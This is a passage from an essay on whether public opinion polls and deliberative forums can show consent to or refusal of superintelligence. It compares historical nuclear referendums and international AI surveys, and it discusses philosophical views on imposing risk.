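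Fishkin has outsiders with different interests vet the materials and lets participants question competing experts. For the forum on AI agents, the lab brought in civil society groups and academics in both countries. This is a reasonable safeguard against a slanted text, but it does less to prevent a slanted choice of question. The companies' forum was about how to develop and deploy agents, which presupposes that companies will develop and deploy them.

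A pollster could go further and write the survey with an opponent. The AI Policy Institute did this for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, by working with an economist who opposed it. Its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the result. If a campaign for a superintelligence ban and an AI company wrote the briefing for respondents together, critics would find it much harder to dismiss the answers, whatever they were.

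### Whether the participants still represent the public

A group that has spent a weekend studying AI no longer resembles the wider public. Fishkin regards this as the purpose of the exercise. In *Democracy and Deliberation* (1991), he wrote that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the question. The result is meant as a recommendation to everyone else, not a forecast of how they will vote.

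That answer works only if the participants resembled the public to begin with. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, and 177 of them (about 2.5%) were willing and available for all four days. These volunteers were more likely than survey respondents as a whole to have a university-level education (49% against 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (7% against 11%). The organisers drew the final 40 participants in a way that corrected some of this. They could not correct for whatever made people willing to spend two weekends discussing AI, and those who find the subject frightening or dull presumably would not have volunteered.

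Fishkin's more ambitious reply is to let everyone deliberate. If most voters had deliberated, the sample would no longer misrepresent an uninformed public. *Deliberation Day*, a book he wrote with Bruce Ackerman in 2004, proposed that the whole country meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. No country has come close to trying this, and finding enough moderators would be difficult. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an automated, AI-assisted moderator can do the job about as well as a human. Another paper, by Fishkin in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, follows participants for a year to see whether their considered opinions influence how they vote in the midterm elections.

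### Pressure within the group

Discussion can distort opinions as well as inform them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to adopt a more extreme version of the view they started with. Confident and educated participants may also do most of the talking, and others may go along with them to avoid an argument.

Fishkin replies that these effects depend on how a discussion is run. Deliberative polls mix people who disagree, and participants don't have to reach a joint conclusion or tell the group how they answered the final survey. According to democracy.community, Stanford's online platform limits each speaking turn to 45 seconds and prompts quiet members to join in. Fishkin told the site that each person has "one voice in a small group of 10" instead of one in millions.

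These rules probably prevent the worst of it. Chatbot users and non-users converged, which is not what Sunstein's theory predicts for like-minded groups. But this doesn't rule out conformity, because people who want to get along would converge too. A control group can't show whether information or conformity caused the change, since its members receive no information and have no discussion. Researchers would need another group that reads the same materials alone, much as the Maryland respondents did. If its members changed their minds in the same way, information would explain the change better than conformity.

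Conformity is a bigger worry in citizens' assemblies, where members negotiate a common text. A few of the 40 Swiss members might have wanted to stop the development of the most advanced AI, but the final list would not show it, because the assembly kept only proposals that won enough support.

### Informed answers as evidence of consent

An informed sample can't consent on behalf of everyone else. If 200 patients study an operation and 150 agree to have it, the surgeon still can't operate on the next patient without asking her. She learns from the other 200 that most people who examined the risk found it acceptable, which might be a good reason to say yes.

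Informed opinion adds more to an ordinary poll when the majority favours superintelligence, because ill-informed consent may count for less than ill-informed refusal. A company that relied on an ordinary poll alone would be claiming permission from people who may not have known what they were permitting. If a deliberative poll found a majority against superintelligence, it would mainly show that the opposition in ordinary polls doesn't depend on ignorance.

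Several people now want to use these methods on the larger question. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls can give only a broad indication of how people would judge different proposals. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, to help set the pace of development. They argue that each company and country would gain from slowing down if it could trust its rivals to do the same. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make public deliberation part of international AI governance.

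Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, points out that supporting deliberative democracy doesn't settle which AI decisions a citizens' assembly should make. Forty or 500 ordinary people can't work out in a few days whether a particular system is safe, when specialists disagree about it. But they could reasonably decide how much risk would be acceptable in return for new medicines, or whose word they would take that a system was safe. The third of Americans who would accept superhuman AI only after someone confirmed its safety have left both questions open.

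## Votes on nuclear weapons and nuclear power that followed polls

No electorate has yet voted on superintelligence, but in two cases people have voted on halting or limiting other dangerous technologies after pollsters asked the public about them. Americans voted in 1982 on freezing the nuclear arsenals, and the Swiss voted in 1990 on two proposals to limit nuclear power.

### The nuclear freeze

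The defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed the freeze in 1979, as *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* recounts. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982 found about seven in ten Americans in favour and two in ten against. Support fell to about three in ten if a freeze would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger, and to about two in ten if either side could cheat without the other noticing.

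People could consistently favour a nuclear freeze that both sides can check and oppose one that one side can secretly break. Most Americans seem to have supported the freeze on conditions that included verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) used the same pattern against the freeze campaign, arguing that for two decades the public had opposed any arms agreement that would leave the United States inferior or rely on the Soviets to police themselves.

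The campaigners had written into their ballot measures the condition that a freeze be verifiable. Oregon's text called for a halt "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides", according to Matassa (1982) in *Oregon awaits the freeze*. The main technical dispute was whether anyone could verify a freeze. The Texas Observer (1982) described critics' fear that the Soviets would cheat, and replied that American intelligence about Soviet weapons factories was very detailed. A voter who found that reply unconvincing could still vote yes, because the measure called only for a verifiable freeze.

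On 2 November 1982, voters approved freeze measures in eight states, the District of Columbia and 29 cities and counties, by an average of 60% to 40%. Jagoda (1982) called the vote the largest referendum in the country's history in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*. According to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, 30% of American voters considered a freeze measure that year.

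Support for a nuclear weapons freeze was 61.5% in Oregon, where pre-election polls had shown somewhat more. It was 52.3% in California, according to UC Law SF (1982), and 66.0% in New Jersey. New Jersey's question also proposed spending the savings on tax cuts and human services, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, which may have raised support. Arizona was the only state to vote no. Its measure would also have created an annual Peace Sunday, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*.

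Support for a freeze was well below the level in the May national poll, where more than three quarters of those who took a side had favoured one. However, the places that voted were not a random sample of the country, and the ballot texts differed from the pollsters' question.

Voters did not approve everything on the ballot. The Orlando Sentinel's *Arms-limit issues win in 38 areas* reports that, on the same day, four western states rejected deposits on drink bottles and California rejected limits on handguns. But those measures would have placed a burden on people, and gun supporters ran a $5 million campaign against the handgun proposal. California's freeze measure had no direct cost to the state and required only that the governor write a letter to Washington.

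### What Congress and Reagan did

President Reagan opposed the freeze and could legally ignore the letters. Since the spring, the White House had run a group of officials from several departments to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion. When a reporter asked Reagan ten days after the vote whether he had evidence of foreign involvement in the American peace movement, he said there was "plenty of evidence", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. In a later poll for Time, 39% of Americans agreed that foreign communists had duped the movement's leaders, but most of the public still rejected Reagan's view that the military build-up must continue at full pace.

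Congress paid more attention. The House rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202. The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982) reports that after the election, CBS counted 55% of the new House members as supporters of the freeze, compared with 49% of the incumbents. In May 1983 the House passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Within three weeks it also released money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October.

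Campaigners had tried to turn voters against individual politicians who opposed a freeze. Robert Michel, a congressman from Illinois, kept his seat despite a television advertisement in which they told voters there that most Americans supported a freeze but he did not. The advertisement was shown on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*.

The two governments never agreed to a general freeze. In 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, but historians disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves. Like polls, the 1982 referendums had little or no legal force.

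### Switzerland's two answers in 1990

Swiss votes can have much more force, because citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote. The amendment passes if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the country's states. After the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, opponents of nuclear power proposed two amendments.

The first was a moratorium, which would prevent the authorities from issuing permits for new nuclear plants for ten years (Menzi, 2010, *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg*). The second was a phase-out, which would ban new plants and close the existing ones "as soon as possible". Its sponsors thought this could take until 2030, but they didn't put a date in the text. The government and both chambers of parliament recommended rejecting both. Opponents warned of electricity shortages and dependence on imports, while supporters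 pointed to the risk of accidents and the unsolved problem of radioactive waste.

Buri and Schloeth (1991), in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1990*, write that people expected the nuclear phase-out to lose, but the outcome stayed open until the end. They cite an earlier survey of attitudes to nuclear power, conducted in June 1989 among 1,066 eligible voters. In that survey, 61% considered nuclear power too dangerous, but only 45% thought Switzerland could manage to give it up.

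On 23 September 1990, 54.5% of voters accepted the moratorium and 52.9% rejected the phase-out, according to the official count in Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (1991). At least 7% of voters must therefore have voted for the moratorium and against the phase-out, much as Americans in 2026 told CBS News that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This group made up 15% of the voters in Buri and Schloeth's survey after the vote, but the true share was probably lower because the survey overstated support for the moratorium by 9 points.

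Most of these people thought a phase-out would make Switzerland more dependent on foreign electricity, while few saw much to lose from a ten-year pause. Yet 45% of them believed the country could give up nuclear power within 20 to 25 years, faster than the phase-out's sponsors intended. Many seem to have voted no because they expected something more abrupt. Of the respondents who could describe the proposal, 37% said it meant an immediate exit. Buri and Schloeth think the sponsors lost some of these votes by leaving the date out.

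The two questions let voters express a graded opinion, and a committed opponent of nuclear power could vote for both proposals. Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's 2025 poll had to choose between a ban and safety mandates, so those who preferred the mandates could not also be counted as supporting the ban.

The moratorium became part of the constitution despite the government's opposition. For ten years the authorities could not license new plants, though existing ones kept running. Ackermann, Berclaz and colleagues (2025), in *Dossier*, describe an "energy armistice" that calmed the conflict during the 1990s. When the moratorium ran out, its supporters needed another vote.

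### When voters reject something they say they want

The table shows the main national votes on limiting nuclear power. The 1984 result is from GfS's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1984*, and the others are from the official count and Ackermann and colleagues.

| Year | Proposal | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Regional votes on whether to allow a nuclear plant | 48.8% |
| 1984 | No further nuclear plants | 45.0% |
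| 1990 | No permits for new plants for ten years | 54.5% |
| 1990 | Close existing plants "as soon as possible" | 47.1% |
| 2003 | Ten more years without new plants, and limits on old ones | 41.6% |
| 2003 | Close all plants by 2014 | 33.7% |
| 2016 | Close all plants by 2029 | 45.8% |

In a survey after the 2003 vote, most respondents opposed building new nuclear plants, as did most of those who had voted against extending the moratorium. This may be partly because the proposal would also have limited plants to 40 years of operation, with any extension open to a referendum. But nearly a third of those who voted against the proposal could give no reason for their vote, so some may not have known what they were rejecting.

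The gap was even larger in 2016. In a survey of voters, 76% said they favoured giving up nuclear power, but the proposal to do it won only 45.8% of the vote. If the survey was accurate, at least 30% of voters wanted the goal but rejected the text. Four fifths of those who voted no said the timetable was unrealistic. The following year voters approved a law that banned new plants but set no closing date for the old ones, which fits that explanation.

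A 2016 poll asking whether Switzerland should give up nuclear power would have found a large and genuine majority in favor, but it would have been a poor guide to whether people would accept a particular law. Polls on prohibiting superintelligence have the same weakness when they don't describe how a prohibition would work. An actual prohibition would have to specify which systems it covers and what happens to those already in use, and each detail could lose the support of some people who like the general idea.

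Voters can misunderstand a proposal even when its text is fixed. The 1979 proposal lost by only 45,447 votes out of nearly 1.9 million. In a survey taken just after the vote, about 15% of no voters believed they had voted against nuclear plants, when they had actually voted against restricting them. If that share was right and all of them had voted as they intended, about 56% of the votes would have been yes. Some yes voters may have made the opposite mistake, though, and the measure would still have needed a majority of the cantons.

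### Support usually falls during the campaign

American ballot measures tend to lose support as the vote approaches. Jarvis (2013), in *Where Did They Go?*, checked this belief against California polls from 1997 to 2010 and found it surprisingly accurate. He also analysed polls on 179 measures between 1958 and 2007, and the changes were consistent with campaigns causing the decline. Elk Grove News' *Do Californians really cool on ballot measures as the election approaches?* (2019) reached a similar conclusion from about 80 measures polled since 1998. The pollster Stuart Elway told Cascade PBS (2024) that 63% of Washington state initiatives since 1992 have lost support during the campaign.

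Elway's explanation is that an initiative may sound reasonable at first, but support drops as voters learn what it implies. Money may matter too. Guber (2001), in *Environmental Voting in the American States*, discusses why environmental measures poll well but often lose. Some scholars blame campaign finance, since opponents typically outspend environmental groups by a wide margin. Guber thinks more research is needed on how and when money matters.

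The Swiss campaign of 1990 seems to have been an exception. Between June 1989 and the survey after the vote, the share who thought giving up nuclear power was feasible rose from 45% to 59%, and the share who considered it too dangerous rose from 61% to 68%. This doesn't prove that support for either amendment rose, because neither question was about voting. But nuclear power was a familiar subject, since the Swiss had already voted on it three times since the start of 1979, and nearly two thirds of 1990 voters said they had made up their minds at least several weeks before the vote.

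Superintelligence is much less familiar, so a measure to ban it would probably lose support as the American measures did. It would start from a strong position, since 68% backed the outline of the Sanders-Casar bill in September 2026. Even if everyone who hadn't taken a side voted no, the measure would fail only if more than a quarter of its supporters changed their minds. That is possible, given how many people in the AI Policy Institute's poll gave up the ban when offered safety mandates instead. Opponents with a large budget could spend months telling voters about such an alternative.

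YouGov's 2023 experiment, in which the critics' reply barely changed support for a pause, did not reproduce the conditions of a real campaign. Respondents saw no advertisements, heard nothing from their party or employer, and had no reason to think their answers would change the law.

### People who stay at home

A poll can count people who don't vote. Turnout on 23 September 1990 was 40.4%, and the 946,077 votes for the moratorium came from 22% of eligible voters. The result still bound everyone, because all eligible voters had the chance to vote.

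Buri and Schloeth asked the others how they would have voted. Of the non-voters, 78% said they would have supported the moratorium and 52% the phase-out. Support in the whole electorate can then be estimated by weighting the official result and the survey answers by turnout:

0.404 × 54.5 + 0.596 × 78 ≈ 69% for the moratorium

0.404 × 47.1 + 0.596 × 52 ≈ 50% for the phase-out

Both estimates are probably too high, because the interviews took place after the result was known and people may like to say they supported the winner. Among those who said they had voted, the survey overstated support by 9 points for the moratorium and 3 for the phase-out. If non-voters exaggerated by the same amounts, the estimates fall to 63% and 48%. With full turnout, the moratorium would still have passed easily, while the phase-out vote would have been close to a tie.

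The survey also missed many non-voters. Among respondents, 59% said they had voted, far above the real turnout. Some were presumably not telling the truth, but Buri and Schloeth also note that people who skip a vote are harder to persuade to answer a survey about it.

A vote can underrepresent people with a stake in the result, because some are ill or away and turnout was lower among those with little schooling. But others stay at home because they have no opinion or can't work out what the proposal would do, and a pollster who presses them for an answer may record a non-attitude. So it isn't obvious that a decision should count everyone who stayed at home. On a ballot about superintelligence, the people who told pollsters in February 2026 that they were unsure about a prohibition could leave the question blank.

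## Polls outside the United States and whose answer counts

Every eligible Swiss voter could vote on nuclear power in 1990. Superintelligence is harder to put to the people it would affect, because a company in one country could build it and everyone on earth would bear the risk. Anthony Aguirre's institute asked 2,000 US adults, though he described this as asking humanity. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a flawless American poll would not show what the other 96% think.

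### British polls on a ban

The clearest polling on a ban outside the United States comes from the UK, where YouGov questioned 2,344 adults online in January 2025 for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 63% supported prohibiting AI that could improve itself, and 73% favoured halting the "quick development of superintelligence". If everyone answered all three questions, at least 13% favoured the halt but did not support a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

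ControlAI describes the measures in its own words instead of quoting the poll questions, which makes some results hard to interpret. For example, it reports 87% support for "a safety regime for AI development". *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) describes the same 87% as backing a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Such a law would allow a company to build superintelligence as long as it didn't release it without proof that it was safe.

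The ban on smarter-than-human AI was the least popular of the measures that ControlAI lists. The 27-point range in support suggests that respondents distinguished between the proposals, but acquiescence may still have raised support for all of them. If it added 8 points, as it seems to have done in the 2023 American survey on regulation, genuine support for the ban was about 52%.

Some British politicians want to act on this opinion. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to support it, and that the government refused. They also asked him to seek an international agreement. A British ban alone would bind Google DeepMind's laboratory in London,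 but not the American and Chinese companies whose systems could harm people in Britain just as much.

### Surveys in the rest of Europe

The surveys from continental Europe are about AI in general. For its *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025), YouGov asked 1,001 German adults in autumn 2025 to choose between effective regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", and letting such technology develop freely. Of these, 59% chose regulation, 19% chose free development and 22% didn't know. YouGov (2026) put what appears to be the same question to 4,668 British adults in February, and 79% chose regulation, 8% chose free development and 13% didn't know.

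*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey of eleven countries. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, which produces text and images. Support was about 60% in Italy and South Korea and over 80% in Britain. This 20-point gap is far too large for chance, and another survey also found the British unusually keen on regulation. A British majority for a ban is therefore a poor guide to whether Italians would support one.

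The French AI safety group CeSIA commissioned a survey from the pollster OpinionWay and published it in spring 2026. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that 8% of French people wanted to speed up AI development, 42% wanted to slow it strongly or pause it temporarily, and half were in neither group. Nearly eight in ten favoured treaties against AI that endangers people's lives or basic rights, but few people would defend AI described that way. CeSIA writes that France has a democratic mandate to push for tighter rules. The figures support that claim better than they would support saying that the French want AI development to pause. CeSIA doesn't report a question about banning superintelligence.

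### Surveys that include China, India and African countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of nationally representative samples totaling 28,333 adults in 24 countries besides the United States. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, among other places, but did not survey China. It asked whether the growing use of AI made people more excited, more concerned, or equally excited and concerned.

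Ipsos (2026) covers China. In its annual AI Monitor, Ipsos asks people separately whether products and services that use AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous, so one person can say yes to both. The table combines figures from the Monitor, the British figure from Ipsos' *The British reserve*, and country results from Pew Research Center (2025).

| Country | More excited (Pew, 2025) | More concerned (Pew) | Equally both (Pew) | No answer (Pew) | Excited about AI products (Ipsos, 2026) |
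|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 50% | 38% | 1% | – |
| Britain | 13% | 39% | 46% | 2% | 29% |
| Brazil | 10% | 48% | 37% | 5% | – |
| South Korea | 22% | 16% | 61% | 1% | 74% |
| Indonesia | 14% | 32% | 49% | 5% | 76% |
| India | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% | 79% |
| Kenya | 17% | 31% | 43% | 10% | – |
| Nigeria | 20% | 24% | 36% | 20% | – |
| South Africa | 18% | 30% | 42% | 10% | – |
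| China | – | – | – | – | 83% |

Neither question mentions superintelligence. Someone in Shanghai who is excited about AI products may be thinking of a translation app, and could still want superintelligence banned. Even fear of AI doesn't reliably show what people want done about it. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about military uses of AI. They found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of these uses.

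Of these multi-country surveys, a 2026 Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries comes closest to addressing superintelligence. Zhang and Johnson write in *AI becomes a top global concern* that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. This is evidence that the worry exists outside English-speaking countries, but it doesn't measure how many people in Nigeria or India would forbid anyone to build superintelligence.

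Pollsters could ask people in China about superintelligence. The military survey shows that researchers can ask Chinese respondents pointed questions about AI, though people there might hesitate to oppose a technology that their government promotes.

### Why countries differ

One possible explanation is that the samples differ more than the countries do. In China, India and Indonesia, the people international pollsters reach online tend to be more urban, better educated and richer than the general population, and they are more likely to have used AI. In the Pew survey, which reached people at home, only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, and awareness rose with national income.

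The Indian figures suggest how much it matters whose answers are counted. In the Pew survey, 55% of all Indians were either more excited than concerned or equally both. Excluding the 26% who gave no answer, many of whom an online panel would never have reached, raises this to 74%, close to the 79% who told Ipsos they were excited. But the same calculation for Britain gives 60%, while only 29% of Britons told Ipsos they were excited. The gap may arise because some Britons who answered "equally" don't feel much excitement or concern.

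Sampling can't explain the differences between rich countries. Nearly everyone in Britain and South Korea is online, yet excitement about AI products is 45 points higher in South Korea.

Trust in government might explain more. Across the countries Pew Research Center surveyed, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was highest in India, where concern about AI was 19%, and lowest in Greece, where concern was 47%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of data on AI, also describes Southeast Asian publics as unusually optimistic about AI and unusually trusting of their governments to regulate it. Indonesia fits this pattern less well in the Pew survey, because concern there was close to the international median of 34%.

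Even if trust in government makes people less worried, it could also make them more willing to accept a ban on superintelligence, which would give the government strong powers over companies. People who trust their government have less reason to fear those powers. Low concern in India is therefore weak evidence that Indians would vote against a ban.

Expected economic gain is a better supported explanation for excitement about AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found in 2025 that excitement seemed tied to economic outlook across 30 countries. Zhang and Johnson report a similar link in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil, the four most hopeful publics in the 2026 poll. In Britain, where nervousness is high, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that six in ten expect AI to eliminate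 more jobs than it creates.

Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey comes closer to showing that economic hopes cause the difference than comparisons between countries can. It varied what AI would do to jobs in a workplace and asked how strictly governments should regulate AI. People wanted the strictest rules when jobs disappeared without any extra profit for the firm, and demand for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. This held across the political spectrum.

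National wealth alone is a poor predictor of concern about AI. Japan and South Korea are rich and relatively unconcerned, while Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans in the Pew survey. Answers also depend heavily on the question, since Public First found Brazilians among the most hopeful about what AI would do for society. The two Brazilian results are compatible, because someone can expect AI to improve her country and still be alarmed by its spread.

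### Counting heads, countries or vetoes

A poll speaks for the population from which the pollster drew the sample, so someone who wants the answer of humanity has to combine national results. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries for Google, which develops AI itself. Each Irish respondent stood for roughly 4,000 adults and each Indian for roughly a million. An average of the national results would count countries equally. To count people equally, one has to weight each country's result by its population:

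worldwide share = (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …) / (N₁ + N₂ + …)

Here each *N* is a country's population and each *p* is the share of its people who gave the answer.

Pew's results for all 25 countries can be averaged by country or by population, though they cover only concern about AI in general. When each country counts equally, an average of 35% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. When countries are weighted by total population, using rounded United Nations estimates, the figures are 29% and 15%. Most of the difference comes from India, which has about two fifths of the people in these countries. Without India, the population-weighted share who were more concerned than excited would be 36%.

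Concerned people outnumber excited ones by either method, and in all 25 countries except Israel and South Korea. But no country had a majority who said they were mainly concerned, so under a rule requiring majorities these countries would have reached no verdict.

These totals don't include China, which has 1.4 billion people. Adding China would make excitement equal concern only if the share of people there who were excited exceeded the share who were concerned by about 36 percentage points. The largest such lead in any of the 25 countries was 8 points, in Israel. The high Chinese figure in the Ipsos survey makes a 36-point lead conceivable, but the questions differ too much to say more.

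No comparable figures exist for consent to superintelligence, so the next example is invented. Five countries vote on whether anyone may build superintelligence, and every adult chooses yes or no.

| Country (invented) | Adults | Would allow it | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 million | 65% | 35% |
| B | 300 million | 35% | 65% |
| C | 100 million | 45% | 55% |
| D | 60 million | 45% | 55% |
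| E | 40 million | 30% | 70% |

Across all five countries, 56% of adults would allow superintelligence because A is so large, but four of the five countries would refuse. If 6% of the adults in C and D switched from refusing to allowing, three of the five countries would be in favour. That is fewer than 10 million people out of 1.5 billion, so the overall share of adults in favour would barely change. If each country had a veto, B or E could still stop the project alone, even though the 28 million people who refuse in E are less than 2% of all the adults.

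The value of the existing polls therefore depends on the rule. If each country had a veto, a sound finding that most Americans refuse would be enough to establish refusal without polling India or any other country. If every person counted equally, the United States and Britain together would supply about 5% of the answers, and their majorities could hardly affect the result. Campaigners who cite an American poll as humanity's refusal need to justify a national veto or give some reason to think that other countries would answer similarly.

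Using polls to measure consent also requires deciding whose answers count. These surveys leave out everyone under 18, who make up nearly a third of humanity and about half of Nigeria's population. Pollsters must also decide how to count people who have barely heard of AI. A close result could depend on whether they exclude the Indian respondents who gave no answer or count them as not having agreed.

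Adding up national answers is also a problem because people may have different projects in mind. In the Public First poll, people trusted AI models from their own country most, as The Next Web reports, and opinion on Chinese models was split. The Pew respondents likewise tended to trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China. Chinese and American respondents who would accept superintelligence may each be picturing one built by their own country. Since consent is permission for a particular act, a worldwide total of 55% in favour could hide majority refusal of every actual project. To find out, pollsters would have to name the builder and ask about the same one everywhere.

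## Whether a majority's answer can permit or forbid

Even a perfect worldwide poll that specified who would build superintelligence would only measure what people want. Someone would still have to explain why the result permits a company to proceed or obliges it to stop. The explanation depends partly on what people have rejected, which varies a good deal between surveys.

### What respondents refused

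The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that offered much the same choices as the institute's January 2025 poll. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban had risen 15 points since the earlier poll when the alternative was no regulation, but only 1 point when the alternative was safety standards. The institute writes that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

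The table compares these results with earlier ones. The last column gives the most that someone could fairly say respondents refused.

| Survey | Question and main answers | Information given | Result | What respondents refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some AI development | The open letter and its fears | 69% support, 13% oppose | Carrying on without a break that year |
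| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Agree or disagree with banning smarter-than-human AI | No definition | 62.9% of those with an opinion agree | Smarter-than-human AI, though possibly by less than half of all adults |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Develop superhuman AI never, only once safe, through normal business, or as fast as possible | A description, with benefits and risks | 30% never, 34% only once safe, 16% one of the other two | Development on present terms |
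| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | Nothing about superintelligence | 63% too quickly | The present speed, but no particular system |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | A description of each policy | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | Leaving companies unregulated |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or safety standards | A description of each policy | 21% ban, 66% standards | The ban, when standards were available |
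| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause plus a permanent ban | An outline of the bill | 68% support, 25% oppose | Leaving the law as it is |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four answers on what AI companies should do about the pace | Nothing about superintelligence | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety | The present pace |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | A short definition | 58% oppose | Companies building it, with no conditions on offer |

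Most of these majorities rejected the way AI development was going when they were polled, whether the alternative was a pause, a bill, a regulator or just a slower pace. This is why campaigns with quite different aims can all quote a poll. Respondents agreed much less about what should happen instead. Whenever a question included an option between a ban and no rules, more people chose that option than the ban.

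### Three claims about the 2025 figures

The 2025 survey is the best one for checking what people can be said to have permitted or forbidden, because it made them choose between positions on the same technology. Three claims about American adults are worth checking against it:

- They consent to the development of superhuman AI on present terms. 16% took a position that fits this.
- They object to its development on present terms. 64% did.
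- They want it banned permanently. 30% did.

Only the claim about objecting has a majority behind it. The survey would have to be wrong by 14 points to change that, more than twice the average error that Mercer and Lau found in opt-in samples. The claim about consent fails even if every ambiguous or unsure respondent is counted as happy for companies to carry on, because the total would be only 36%. Adding the same people to those who said "never" would raise that group from 30% to 50%, which is still not a majority.

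The 34% who gave conditional support count as objectors until someone meets their condition, but not as supporters of a permanent ban, since they could have chosen "never" and didn't.

Three days before the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, wrote that the results signalled "a clear mandate" to "advance cautiously and responsibly". That fits the respondents who would support superhuman AI under certain conditions, but those who think it should never exist don't want companies to advance towards it, even cautiously.

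The poll on the Sanders-Casar bill makes the claim about a permanent ban harder to dismiss. A year after 30% said "never", 68% of likely voters backed a package that included a permanent ban. Perhaps people had become more alarmed, or many accepted the ban to get the pause. The 68% is also close to the 64% who objected to present terms, as we would expect if those people support almost any proposal to change those terms.

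The June results favour that last explanation, since only 21% preferred even a temporary ban to safety standards, though that ban covered more than superintelligence. A pollster could settle the matter by asking whether Congress should ban superintelligence permanently or only until scientists agree that it is safe.

### The argument from refusal

Anthony Aguirre's complaint that no developer had asked humanity implies an argument with four steps:

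1. Building superintelligence would impose a grave risk on everyone.
2. It is wrong to impose a grave risk on people without their permission.
3. Polls show that the public has not given permission.
4. So it is wrong to build superintelligence.

Like the complaint itself, this version doesn't need the polls, since nobody has asked most of humanity for permission. The polls matter if the second step is instead that it is wrong to impose a grave risk on people who have refused it. This principle is weaker, so it is easier to defend.

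Whether the risk seems grave depends on whose estimate one accepts. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead safety research at the AI company Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. About 40,000 of roughly 340 million Americans die on the roads each year, a risk of about 0.12% over a decade. Hubinger's figure is more than 80 times that. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will consider superintelligence safer than driving.

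No calculation can settle this. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes that when we speak of a risk, we must be uncertain about the outcome but also know something about it. We know very little about superintelligence, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. A company that says nobody can estimate the probability cannot also tell people that it is negligible.

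### Whether imposing a risk needs permission

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described the basic difficulty of deciding whether imposing a tiny chance of death on someone violates her rights, as killing her would. If it does, nobody may drive a car or fly a plane over a house. Otherwise, there must be some probability at which a risk becomes a violation, and a theory of rights doesn't specify it.

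Nozick considered letting people impose risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. He saw that this would leave everyone afraid, including people who are never harmed and so never compensated. The idea fails more completely for superintelligence, because if the risk is extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

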